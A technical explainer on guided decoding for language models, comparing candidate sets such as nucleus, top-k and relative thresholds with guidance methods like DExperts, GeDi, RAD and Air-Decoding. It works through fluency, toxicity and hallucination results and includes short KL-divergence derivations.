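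Human raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling for coherence by 2.6 to 1, averaged over two expert models and three kinds of text. For fluency the ratio was 1.4 to 1, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the six comparisons. For stories generated with the smaller expert model, raters judged nucleus sampling more fluent in 49% of cases and contrastive decoding more fluent in 40%.

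### DExperts and its nucleus

*DExperts* makes its cut before it adds guidance, and in its detoxification experiment the set was the base model's nucleus with P = 0.9. GPT-2 Large continued 10,000 harmless prompts by up to 20 tokens, 25 times each, and a larger GPT-2 model measured perplexity. "Toxicity" below is the proportion of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic:

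| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no guidance | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |

The full method reduced toxicity by three quarters while raising perplexity by 27%, and crowd workers found its continuations as fluent as the unguided ones. But every method used a nucleus of 0.9, and no run combined the models over the whole vocabulary, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the nucleus from that of well-matched expert models. GeDi's much higher perplexity doesn't isolate the effect of the nucleus either, because GeDi uses a different scorer and its own filter.

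The last row shows a version of *DExperts* that uses the base model as the expert, which makes it very similar to contrastive decoding. The nucleus size and the weight of 2.0 were the same as in the full method, but perplexity was 52 instead of 32 and the text was more repetitive. A nucleus of 0.9 therefore still allows a poorer guidance score to damage the text considerably. A stronger weight also raised perplexity. In the sentiment experiment, with a weight of 3.2, the large models raised the share of positive continuations to neutral prompts from 50% to 94%, but perplexity rose 57%, from 29.28 to 45.83.

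A third experiment had to use a top-k set because OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Guided decoding over those tokens still reduced the same toxicity measure from 0.515 to 0.111, which suggests that a harmless alternative is usually well within the first hundred.

### The cost of the cut and the cost of the guidance

A short derivation shows why a good candidate set doesn't make guidance harmless. Let S be the candidate set and p(S) the total probability that the base model gives to it. Restricting the base model to S and rescaling gives p_S(v) = p(v)/p(S). The guided distribution q is zero outside S, so its KL divergence from the base model is

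KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) ln( q(v) / p(v) )
= Σ q(v) ln( q(v) / (p_S(v) · p(S)) )
= KL(q‖p_S) − ln p(S)

with all sums over S. The term −ln p(S) is the cost of the cut itself, and a decoder pays it even at w = 0. KL(q‖p_S) is the cost of guidance inside the set. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm version of the bit.

A nucleus of 0.9 keeps at least 90% of the probability, so the cut adds at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats per token, to the divergence from the base model. After "middle", the cut adds −ln 0.96, or 0.04 nats, and guidance adds nothing at any weight. Without a candidate set, guidance at w = 3 produced a divergence of 5.8. After "was", the cut adds nothing, but guidance adds 1.03 nats at w = 1 and approaches −ln 0.2, or 1.61, as w grows. That increase is harmless because "beautiful" fits. But if guidance put all its weight on a token with a base probability of 1%, the total divergence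 would be 4.6 nats, and a nucleus can easily contain such a token.

The relative threshold gives a different guarantee. It doesn't limit the cost of the cut to a small fixed number. In the example with one token at 5% and 250 at 0.38%, it keeps only 5% of the probability, which costs 3.0 nats. What it limits is how improbable the chosen token can be:

| Rule | Least probable token it can keep | Most the cut can cost |
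|---|---|---|
| Top-k set | No useful minimum | No useful maximum |
| Nucleus, P = 0.9 | About 2 in a million with 50,000 tokens | 0.105 nats |
| Relative threshold, θ = 0.1 | One tenth of the top token's probability | No fixed maximum |

The figure for the nucleus follows from its definition. Just before the last token is added, more than 10% of the probability is still outside the set, spread over at most 50,000 tokens. The last token added is the most probable of these, so its probability must be at least 0.1/50,000.

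The minimum also limits the effect of a large guidance weight. With a threshold of 0.1, the base probabilities of any two candidates differ by at most a factor of ten, or 2.30 in natural log. Greedy decoding therefore picks the higher-scored candidate over the other once w times their difference in score exceeds 2.30. If one token beats all the others by that much, a larger w doesn't change the choice at that step. However large w is, the perplexity of the finished text under the base model is at most ten times what it would be if every chosen token had been as probable as the base model's most likely token at that position. This limit is loose, and a text near it would read badly. Like a top-k set, the threshold doesn't prevent loops.

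### When the confident token is the wrong one

Like a small k, both rules can remove the word that guidance should promote. In the ARGS example, "Hacking a bank account", "is" had 89% of the probability of "requires" and would easily pass a threshold of 0.1. But if its logit had been 2.31 lower than that of "requires", the threshold would have removed it.

In the sentiment results in *DExperts*, guidance made 94% of continuations positive for neutral prompts, but only 36% for prompts that almost always led the base model to a negative continuation. The nucleus may have excluded positive words that guidance needed, or the words may have been available but the guidance weight too small to overcome the base model's preference. The experiment didn't vary the nucleus and the weight separately.

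A lower threshold would loosen the restriction. With θ = 0.01, the set after "middle" also contains the full stop, which ends the sentence acceptably, but still excludes "wonderful", which is only 0.1% as probable as "of". Experiments beyond this example are needed to find how low θ can go in a real vocabulary before ungrammatical tokens get in.

### The threshold without the guidance

Restricting the candidates changes the text even without guidance, because the base model no longer samples unlikely tokens. Comparing guidance plus a threshold with unrestricted sampling therefore measures both effects together. The control is to sample from the base model with the same threshold but without the guidance score.

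The clearest controls of this kind come from models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture, and several versions of contrastive decoding try to prevent this by comparing the model with a weakened copy. VCD adds noise to the copy's image, ICD gives the copy a misleading instruction, and SID leaves the copy only the least informative parts of the image. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reported that, with sampling, the threshold alone significantly improved answers to yes-or-no questions about which objects were present. It attributes this to the threshold removing so many candidates that sampling becomes mostly greedy decoding, which does better on those questions.

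Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the test to free descriptions of 500 photographs. They compared plain sampling, VCD and SID with the threshold, the threshold without any contrast, and greedy decoding. The figures are the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better, and θ is 0.1:

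| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD with threshold | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with threshold | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Threshold only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On LLaVA, SID improved on plain sampling by 5.6 points and the threshold alone by 4.0, or 71% of SID's gain. On a second measure, the percentage of mentioned objects that were absent from the image, the threshold alone achieved 43% of SID's gain. In all the other comparisons, the threshold alone did better than the complete method. On Qwen, it gained 7.7 points, about three times as much as VCD and nearly five times as much as SID. VCD and SID also used the threshold, so adding the contrast apparently made the descriptions worse on Qwen and InternVL.

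With 500 photographs, each of these percentages has a standard error of about two points. Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast in VCD with random numbers of similar size and kept the threshold. This gave 51.4% on LLaVA, better than the 53.4% for the threshold alone. Random numbers contain no information about the photograph, so the two-point difference is probably due to chance.

At the usual setting of θ = 0.1, the threshold moves sampled text towards greedy decoding but leaves it far from identical. Bendre and colleagues measured the overlap between the vocabularies of two answers, where 1 means the vocabularies are identical. On LLaVA, the overlap with the greedy answer was 0.34 for plain sampling, 0.41 at θ = 0.1 and 0.97 at θ = 1, where only the top token remains. On a test of general answer quality, the threshold alone achieved 69% of greedy decoding's improvement over sampling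 on Qwen, but only 27% on InternVL and 10% on LLaVA.

Further tests in *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) support the role of the threshold but suggest that the contrast can sometimes help too. All four contrastive methods tested mentioned fewer absent objects with the threshold on than with it off, although the contrast was the same. The contrast was then tested without any candidate filtering, on questions with five possible answers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC, another method that alters the visual information, but fell to 69.2% with VCD. Tripling the weight of the contrast raised ICD to 83.2% and AvisC to 87.2%, but lowered SID to 77.2% and VCD to 63.3%. So the value of a contrast depends on how reliably it favours the right answer. These results don't mean that free text could do without a threshold, because a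 false positive like "NetMessage" can do little harm when there are only five possible answers.

Text-only guidance needs the same control, but the percentages from the three studies don't carry over to it, because all three measured errors about images rather than fluency, and a reward model provides different information from a handicapped copy. The ARGS results allow a rough comparison. Moving from nucleus sampling to greedy decoding accounts for 35% of ARGS-greedy's reward gain over nucleus sampling on the fine-tuned model and 39% on the original model. The remaining 65% and 61% came from guidance by the reward model, though that same model was used to score the gains.

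In open-ended writing, moving towards greedy decoding can also make the text much worse. On the Wikipedia prompts, Li and colleagues measured a diversity of 0.02 and a MAUVE score of 0.05 for greedy decoding with GPT-2 XL, because the text looped. Contrastive decoding scored 0.89 for diversity and 0.92 for MAUVE. A threshold alone can't explain this improvement, since the strictest threshold is greedy decoding. In this case the contrast prevented the loops, while the threshold kept the text from becoming incoherent.

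### Thresholds that adapt to entropy

A fixed θ already adapts to confidence, because the cutoff rises and falls with the top token's probability. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, add a second adjustment based on entropy. Their method tries to stop image-and-text models from agreeing with a leading question by contrasting the model's answer with its answer to a neutral version. The threshold is

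θ = θ₀ + μ · (1 − H / log|V|)

where H is the entropy of the base model's distribution, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and θ₀ and μ are settings. The threshold is strictest when the model is certain and falls to θ₀ when all tokens are equally likely.

In practice the adjustment hardly varies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log|V| is 10.8. If θ₀ and μ are both 0.1, the threshold is 0.198 after "middle" and 0.187 after "was", even though the model is nearly certain of the next token after "middle" and very uncertain after "was". At 80% of the positions that Wang and colleagues analysed, entropy would change this threshold by about 0.006 at most. Dividing entropy by a number much smaller than log|V| would make the threshold more responsive to it.

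It is also unclear whether adapting the threshold helps. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the adaptive settings with fixed ones, accuracy on questions about objects in images dropped slightly but consistently. They fixed both the threshold and the strength of the contrast, so either could have caused the drop, and the test didn't measure fluency.

Fixed thresholds remain common. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a text-only model with a copy missing some of its layers. It keeps θ at 0.1, as do all but one of the methods it is compared with. The exception is END, which adjusts token probabilities according to how they develop across the model's layers. For END, Yu and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The choice had little effect on open-ended answers but made a notable difference on multiple-choice questions. This is probably because multiple-choice tests score prewritten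 answers, which may contain words that a strict threshold excludes, whereas in open-ended generation the model can choose another word.

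## GeDi's filter, which removes tokens the classifier dislikes

The candidate sets described so far depend on the base model's probabilities, so they can fail when the base model gives the wrong word a high probability. GeDi's filter uses the classifier's probabilities instead. Krause and colleagues give an example in which the text so far is "Do I look like I give a" and GPT-2's next word is a curse. GeDi can remove the curse, and the guided text in the example continues with "good impression?" But a filter based on the classifier's probabilities doesn't directly check whether a word fits the sentence.

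### A class probability for every token

GeDi's scorer is a class-conditional language model, which reads a label such as "positive" or "negative" before the text and predicts the next token accordingly. At each step the program runs it twice, once with the wanted label c and once with the opposite label c̄. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If both labels are equally likely in advance, Bayes' rule gives the class probability

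P(c | x) = P(x | c) / (P(x | c) + P(x | c̄))

where x is the text so far plus one candidate token. The guided distribution is then

q(v) ∝ p(v) · P(c | x)^ω

GeDi scores the whole vocabulary with two runs of its scorer, whereas FUDGE and ARGS must score each candidate separately. With a 345-million-parameter scorer and a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, Krause and colleagues found that guidance added about 60% to the computation time. The older method PPLM could add nearly 2,000%.

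Comparing two labels also reduces the influence of the scorer's training texts. A scorer trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" a high probability under both labels, so the effect largely cancels. When Krause and colleagues generated text from the scorer with only the positive label, a passage from a novel turned into a film review. When they used GPT-2 guided by the contrast between the labels, the passage remained a story and became warmer in tone.

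However, the class probability doesn't depend on whether a token is plausible, so a very unlikely token can score high, as "NetMessage" did in contrastive decoding.

### The filter step by step

The filter has two settings, ρ and τ, and works on the guided distribution q:

1. Rank all tokens by class probability, highest first.
2. Go down the ranking and keep tokens until together they hold at least ρ of the probability in q.
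3. Also keep every other token whose class probability is above τ.
4. Set the probability of all remaining tokens to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The painting hung in the" and the wanted quality is positive sentiment. The base and class probabilities below are invented, ω is 2, ρ is 0.2 and τ is 0.8:

| Next token | Base probability | Class probability | Guided, before the filter | Guided, after the filter |
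|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 1% | 0.95 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| beautiful | 14% | 0.90 | 33.6% | 59.8% |
| palace | 10% | 0.82 | 19.9% | 35.5% |
| middle | 50% | 0.50 | 37.1% | 0 |
| basement | 25% | 0.30 | 6.7% | 0 |

"Love" ranks first but holds only 2.7% of the guided probability. Adding "beautiful" brings the total to 36.3%, which is above ρ, so step 2 ends. Step 3 adds "palace" because 0.82 is above τ. The filter removes "middle", although it is the most likely token both under the base model and after guidance. It keeps "love", which makes little sense here, and nearly doubles its probability. A relative threshold of 0.1 would have removed "love" and kept the other four.

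Krause and colleagues present the filter as a way of "steering generation more aggressively". The example shows this effect, since greedy decoding would choose "beautiful" with the filter and "middle" without it. The filter is therefore more a part of the guidance than one of the safeguards, even though it restricts the candidate set.

### What protects fluency inside the filter

Only ρ and τ limit the classifier's influence on the filter. If ρ were close to 0 and no token were exempt, the filter would keep only "love". Setting ρ to 0.2 adds "beautiful" and lowers the probability of "love" from 100% to 7.4%. The exemption for tokens above τ adds "palace" and lowers it further, to 4.8%.

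The floor ρ also guarantees that the filter keeps any token with more than 1 − ρ of the guided probability. The other tokens together hold less than ρ, so step 2 can't finish without it. At ρ = 0.2, any token with more than 80% is kept, however low the classifier scores it. "Of" after "The painting hung in the middle" would therefore survive weak guidance. But if a large ω has already reduced "of" from a base probability of 96% to a guided probability of 10%, the floor no longer protects it.

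The exemption has a similar limit. It keeps acceptable words from being removed, but it also lets in any implausible token with a high class probability. Only the token's low base probability then keeps it from being chosen. That is usually enough under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. In the example, greedy decoding never picks "love", but sampling picks it about once in 21 draws.

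### Why the guidance fades as the text grows

The class probability depends on the whole text, so in a long text the next token may hardly change it. Krause and colleagues illustrate Bayes' rule with a short positive review on which the scorer's loss is 2.4 nats per token under the positive label and 2.9 under the negative one. The difference adds 0.5 per token to the log-odds of the positive class. After 10 such tokens the class probability would be 99.3%, and after 100 it would be practically 1 whichever token came next, so the scores would hardly distinguish between candidates.

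GeDi avoids this by raising the probabilities of the text to the power α/t before applying Bayes' rule, where t is the number of tokens and α is a scale learned in training. This makes the log-odds an average over the text instead of a sum. With α = 1, the review's class probability is 62% at any length.

This has a side effect on guidance, which a short derivation from the formula makes clear. Let d_j be the log-probability of token j under the wanted label minus its log-probability under the opposite label. The log-odds of the wanted class are

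L = (α/t) · (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_t)

All candidates for position t share the earlier terms, so two candidates a and b differ by

L(a) − L(b) = (α/t) · (d(a) − d(b))

One token's influence on the log-odds therefore shrinks as 1/t. The guidance score is the logarithm of the class probability, and this score never changes faster than L. Guidance can thus add at most ω · (α/t) · |d(a) − d(b)| to the log-odds of a against b. With ω fixed, this limit is ten times lower at token 200 than at token 20.

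The *Air-Decoding* example, in which "good" had a class probability of 0.909 and "of" 0.375, shows how large the effect is. If the earlier text is neutral, α is 1 and ω is 30, guidance multiplies the odds of "good" against "of" as follows:

| Position of the token | Factor in favour of "good" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 166,000 |
| 10 | 56 |
| 50 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 1.2 |

Without the exponent α/t, the factor would be about 340 billion at every position. With a larger α, each factor applies later in the text, so the factor of 56 would apply at token 100 if α were 10. An ω of 30 is hard to compare with a weight of 1 or 3 in a method that doesn't divide by length, because it can overwhelm the base model in the first few tokens and have almost no effect after a few hundred.

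Unlike the weighting, the filter doesn't weaken as the text gets longer, because dividing every candidate's log-odds by t doesn't change their ranking in step 1. If "The painting hung in the" comes late in a long, neutral text, the guided distribution over the same five next words is almost the same as the base model's. "Love", "beautiful" and "palace" together hold about 25% of the probability, enough to reach ρ, and all class probabilities are close to 0.5, so no word is exempt. The filter therefore removes "middle", even though it would clearly be the most likely word under the weighting alone.

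If the long text is instead already clearly positive, the candidates' class probabilities are all close to that of the text, perhaps 0.9, so every token is above τ and the filter removes nothing. Late in a text, the exemption therefore tends to apply to every candidate or to none.

### Settings and the repetition penalty

In their 2020 preprint, Krause and colleagues set ω to 30, ρ to 0.2 and τ to 0.8. For detoxification, they added a bias of 2 and raised τ to 0.97. If the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of the non-toxic class, it would raise a class probability of 0.8 to 0.967, so a τ of 0.97 would exempt almost the same tokens as 0.8 did without the bias.

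Such a bias would also make the guidance gentler. If a toxic prompt left the text with a class probability of 0.3, the bias would raise it to 0.76. The logarithm of the class probability is flatter there, so small differences between tokens would affect the guidance only about a third as much.

GeDi decodes greedily, so it needs a repetition penalty. It takes one from *CTRL* (2019), the paper on an earlier language model controlled by labels. The penalty divides a token's logit by a constant θ if that token has already appeared. *CTRL* recommends near-greedy decoding with θ at about 1.2, and GeDi uses the same value.

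Dividing a repeated token's logit by 1.2 lowers it if it is positive but raises it if it is negative. A logit of −12, for example, would rise to −10, making the token more likely. GeDi therefore rescales the logits so that the highest is 10. If it does this by adding a constant, the rescaling doesn't change the probabilities. When the top token is a repeat, the division then always lowers its logit from 10 to 8.33, which cuts its odds relative to a new word by a factor of 5.3.

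However, fluent text has to repeat grammatical words such as "of", so a penalty against loops can make broken sentences more likely. If "of" has already appeared, the penalty lowers the odds of "of" over "wonderful" after "The painting hung in the middle" from 960:1 to about 181:1. With the sentiment scores used earlier for that sentence, "wonderful" would overtake "of" at a guidance weight of 1.7 instead of 2.3.

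### How readers rated the text

For detoxification, Krause and colleagues generated text from 100 prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations. Annotators rated toxicity from 1 to 3 and linguistic quality from 1 to 4, with instructions to judge quality independently of toxicity:

| Model | Toxicity | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GPT-2 guided by GeDi | 1.17 | 3.44 |

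Guidance reduced toxicity without visible loss of quality. The apparent gain in quality is borderline significant (p = 0.05), and some annotators may have marked text down for offensive language despite the instructions. Krause and colleagues also report high linguistic quality when steering towards news topics. When the models continued passages from books, raters found the guided text as book-like as text from unguided GPT-2.

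These ratings are for the complete method, so they don't show whether the filter helped or harmed fluency. Krause and colleagues consider the exact combination of weighting and filtering less important than having a class probability for every token. The good ratings may also depend on greedy decoding, which skips the implausible tokens that the filter lets through. GeDi's high perplexity in the comparison with *DExperts* was measured on sampled text, where those tokens can be drawn.

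## Capping and rescaling the guidance score

A candidate set limits which tokens the program can choose, but a strong guidance score can still raise almost any token in the set to the top. Capping or rescaling the score limits how far it can raise a token.

### Why the spread matters and the average doesn't

Only differences in score matter, so scores of 100, 100 and 101 have the same effect as 0, 0 and 1. The strength of guidance therefore depends on the range R, the difference between the highest and lowest values of w · r(v) in the candidate set S. Guidance can't change the odds between two candidates by more than a factor of exp(R).

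The range also limits the KL divergence between the guided distribution q and p_S, the base model restricted to S. Write s(v) for w · r(v), and let q_λ be the distribution with guidance at a fraction λ of full strength:

q_λ(v) = p_S(v) · exp(λ · s(v)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ p_S(v) · exp(λ · s(v))

1. The first derivative of log Z(λ) is the average of s under q_λ, and the second derivative is its variance, Var_λ(s).
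2. At full strength, log(q(v)/p_S(v)) = s(v) − log Z(1), so KL(q‖p_S) is the average of s under q minus log Z(1).
3. Since log Z(0) = 0, integration by parts turns this into KL(q‖p_S) = ∫ λ · Var_λ(s) dλ, with λ running from 0 to 1.
4. If all values of a variable lie within an interval of length R, its variance is at most R²/4.
5. The integral of λ from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so KL(q‖p_S) ≤ R²/8.

A second limit is KL(q‖p_S) ≤ R. It holds because log Z(1) is at least the lowest s(v), so s(v) − log Z(1) is at most R for every token. The first limit is tighter when R is below 8.

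Both limits can be very loose. After "The painting hung in the middle", the range at w = 1 is 3, so the limit is 1.1 nats. The actual divergence is only 0.04 nats, because "wonderful" starts with so little probability. After "The painting was", the range is 4, the limit is 2 nats and the divergence is 1.03 nats.

The first step of the derivation also shows that guidance raises the average score at a rate equal to the score's variance. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives the same relation for whole responses. If rewards follow a mixture of normal distributions, guidance shifts each component's mean by w times that component's variance.

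The expected divergences of the individual steps add up over a whole text. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves a limit of T · B/β for responses of up to T tokens, where B bounds the reward and 1/β is our w, and stresses the importance of a bounded reward for this reason. The proof covers ARGS and a related method, Controlled Decoding. But the guarantee is weak. For 128 tokens with a range of 3 at each step, the linear limit is 384 nats and the quadratic limit is 144. Forcing "wonderful" after "middle" adds 6.9 nats, so even the quadratic limit allows 20 such breaks.

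### What a cap does to the two examples

At w = 3, the product w · r for "wonderful" is 9, and the word has an 89% chance after "middle". If the program caps the product at 3, guidance raises the word's odds only 20-fold, and its chance falls to 2.0%. After "was", where guidance is useful, the same cap lowers the chance of "beautiful" only from over 99.9% to 88%.

The cap has to apply to the product of w and r, not to r alone. Capping r at 1 gives the same result at w = 3, but at w = 9 the product is 9 again. The scores also need a floor, because a very low score for "of" breaks the sentence just as a very high score for "wonderful" does. GeDi's score, for example, is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't exceed 0 but can fall without limit.

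A cap also cannot replace the candidate set. Suppose unsuitable tokens together make up 1% of the base model's probability over the full vocabulary, and the scorer gives each of them the highest score and every other token 0. Even with scores capped at 3, the unsuitable tokens' share rises to 17%.

### RAD, a reward between 0 and 1

ARGS puts no limit on its rewards. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use a reward model whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Their method, RAD, keeps the base model's k most likely tokens, scores each one, and samples from

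softmax(z + β · ρ)

where z holds the logits of the k tokens, ρ their rewards, and β is the guidance weight.

The reward model is a GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters. Like FUDGE's classifier, it learns to score unfinished texts, but later prefixes count for more. For a text of l tokens with the label r̂, the loss is

L = Σ t · (r_t − r̂)² / (l(l + 1)/2)

where r_t is the prediction after t tokens. In a 20-token text, the complete text has 9.5% of the total weight and the first token alone only 0.5%. This makes sense, since a single word rarely reveals how a text will turn out, although Deng and Raffel don't test the loss against equal weights. The model reads from left to right and stores its earlier computation, so at each step it processes only the k new tokens. With k = 20, they estimate that RAD multiplies the cost of decoding by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but adds only about 3% for LLaMA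 65B.

For detoxification, the base model was GPT-2 Large, and the reward model learned from 2 million comments with human toxicity ratings. "Toxicity" here means the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over the prompts. Without guidance it was 0.384, with a perplexity of 11.31:

| β | Toxicity, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Toxicity, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
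| 10 | 0.265 | 12.54 | 0.267 | 16.86 |
| 20 | 0.232 | 12.57 | 0.233 | 17.04 |
| 30 | 0.211 | 12.69 | 0.210 | 17.27 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 13.06 | 0.183 | 17.62 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 13.70 | 0.146 | 18.97 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 15.93 | 0.112 | 23.63 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 19.97 | 0.099 | 32.84 |

With k = 20 candidates, raising β from 10 to 100 nearly halved toxicity and raised perplexity by only 9%. Raising k from 20 to 50 at β = 10 increased perplexity by 34% and did not reduce toxicity. In this task, a larger k made the text more varied but did not improve control.

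Sentiment was harder on the text. The next table shows the share of positive continuations for prompts that had never led the unguided model to a positive one:

| β | Positive, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Positive, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0% | 12.86 | 22.4% | 17.98 |
| 20 | 35.2% | 14.60 | 41.6% | 21.02 |
| 30 | 43.9% | 16.70 | 52.3% | 25.02 |
| 40 | 48.4% | 19.23 | 57.9% | 28.99 |
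| 50 | 51.2% | 21.77 | 61.6% | 33.97 |
| 60 | 53.2% | 25.06 | 63.6% | 39.23 |

Up to about 50% positive, the smaller set reaches the same share at a lower perplexity. Its gains then flatten, and the two curves meet at a perplexity of about 25. Beyond that, the larger set does better, presumably because the positive words that fit a negative prompt often rank below twentieth. Steering positive prompts towards negative text gave the same pattern. At β = 60, 45% of continuations were still positive with 20 candidates, compared with 29% with 50. Neutral prompts needed much weaker guidance, and β = 10 was enough to make 86% of their continuations positive with either set size.

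RAD's perplexities are far lower than the 32.41 that its table lists for *DExperts*, partly because of the sampling. The unguided model already had a perplexity of 25.45 in the *DExperts* experiment, against 11.31 in RAD's, probably because Deng and Raffel sampled from a smaller set of tokens. Relative to these baselines, *DExperts* raised perplexity by 27% and RAD at β = 50 by 15%. RAD also reached a slightly lower toxicity, so it still leads, but by a much smaller margin.

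### Whether the bound still limits anything

With rewards between 0 and 1, the range R can't exceed β, so guidance can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e^β. At β = 1 this is a strict limit of 2.7. At β = 10, the smallest value in the tables, the limit is 22,026, which is enough to lift "wonderful" over "of", and at β = 100 it is about 2.7 × 10^43. The bound on the reward therefore has no practical effect on the text at any of the weights Deng and Raffel used.

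The small differences between the rewards, together with the top-k set, must have kept the text readable. "Wonderful" overtakes "of" when the gap between their rewards exceeds 6.87/β, which is 0.69 at β = 10, 0.07 at β = 100 and 0.02 at β = 300. In detoxification, most candidates at most positions are equally harmless, so their rewards should be almost identical. Many more words carry some sentiment than are toxic. This would explain why, at β = 50 and k = 20, perplexity was 13.06 for detoxification and 21.77 for positive sentiment, although the bound, the base model and the size of the reward model were the same.

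Small reward gaps are also more easily obscured by noise. The toxicity model's mean squared error on test comments was 0.0147, or a typical error of 0.12. At β = 100, an error of that size in one token's reward would change its odds by a factor of about 180,000. The effect is smaller in practice because errors shared by all candidates cancel out, but a weight of 100 or more still relies on the reward model being very consistent across candidates.

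Meta's LLaMA models needed even larger weights. With k = 20 and β = 100, guided LLaMA 65B had a toxicity of 0.232, compared with 0.148 for GPT-2 Large. At β = 500, its toxicity fell to 0.133, but perplexity was 28.64, compared with 10.42 for the unguided model, and the share of distinct three-word sequences dropped from 0.80 to 0.73. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA's tokenizer splits words differently from GPT-2's, so the reward model receives unfamiliar fragments and gives distorted scores. They recommend using a small reward model from the same family as the base model.

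### Attribute collapse and Air-Decoding's remedy

Perplexity rises steadily in the RAD tables, but Zhong and colleagues describe a more abrupt change, attribute collapse, which begins when the guidance strength ω passes a critical value. Their collapsed samples either repeat one phrase, such as "waste of time", or string together fragments that aren't words. Perplexity reliably detects only the second kind.

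Strong guidance also damages text from masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measured perplexity at nine guidance weights from 0 to 4 on seven subtasks. Perplexity was lowest at a weight of 0.5 on every subtask. On the sentiment tasks, weak guidance lowered it from 84 to 31. Perplexity rose at weights above about 1, and at 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times the minimum.

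Air-Decoding's remedy is to compress the scorer's probabilities before computing the class probability. The scorer consists of two versions of GPT-2, one tuned on 5,000 positive film reviews and the other on 5,000 negative ones. Where GeDi would use each version's probability p for a token, Air-Decoding uses −1/ln p. For the first token after "The painting", the paper's example works out as follows:

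| | good | of |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, positive model | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Probability, negative model | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Class probability | 0.909 | 0.375 |
| −1/ln p, positive model | 0.434 | 0.285 |
| −1/ln p, negative model | 0.217 | 0.334 |
| Class probability after the remedy | 0.667 | 0.46 |

"Good" still scores higher, but at ω = 5 guidance favours it by only about 6 to 1 instead of 84 to 1. The compression is much stronger for very rare tokens. If the two models gave a token the probabilities that "NetMessage" had in contrastive decoding, its class probability would fall from 0.99997 to 0.61.

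The strength sweep compared guidance with and without the remedy on GPT-2 Medium. For sentiment, both versions reached high accuracy at high strength. Fluency kept worsening as ω rose without the remedy, but perplexity stayed within a stable range with it. At ω = 140, the full method had a perplexity of 26.66, and 96.8% of its texts had the wanted sentiment. Variety declined slightly, as the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.844 at ω = 10 to 0.785 at ω = 140.

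In the other tasks the advantage was less clear. When steering towards news topics, the version without the remedy lost less fluency than it had for sentiment. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to more balanced training data. In detoxification, the version without the remedy lost fluency but produced less toxic text than the version with it. Part of the gain in fluency may therefore come from weaker guidance. In the "good" and "of" example, the remedy has the same effect as dividing ω by 2.4.

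The sentiment result is harder to dismiss because accuracy was high in both versions. Zhong and colleagues counted how many of the 200 most likely tokens after guidance were also among the top 200 of both the base model and the scorer. The share settled at about 10% with the remedy and 1% without it. The remedy therefore leaves more words that both fit the sentence and carry the sentiment. But it needs a well-trained scorer. Despite the remedy, perplexity kept rising with ω when the scorer had fewer than 500 training texts per class, but it stayed stable with more than 1,000.

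An ω of 140 still seems far too large. At the first token, it would favour "good" over "of" by a factor of about 3 × 10²² with the remedy and about 10⁵⁴ without it. The text probably stays fluent because Air-Decoding, unlike GeDi, doesn't correct the class probability for length, so that probability soon approaches 1 whichever token comes next. Once the earlier text has a 99% probability of being positive, the factor of 3 × 10²² shrinks to 2.6, and at 99.9% it shrinks to 1.1. If so, the guidance mostly affects the first few tokens. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the fundamental reason the remedy works.

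The remedy also exaggerates differences between high probabilities instead of compressing them, because −1/ln p grows without limit as p approaches 1. Suppose the positive model gives "of" 0.97 and the negative model gives it 0.99. The ordinary class probability is 0.495, which is rightly neutral, but the remedy lowers it to 0.248. A relative threshold or a nucleus would usually prevent the damage at such positions by leaving only one candidate.

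### Training the scorer to stay near a baseline

Instead of compressing the scores afterwards, one can train the scorer to give most tokens almost the same score. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, do this in RAD-Q, a faster version of RAD. It splits the score into two parts:

r(v) = baseline(text so far) + Δ(v)

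The baseline is the same for every candidate, so it cancels, and only the change Δ(v) guides the text. One pass of the reward model gives Δ(v) for the whole vocabulary, whereas RAD has to process each of the k candidates.

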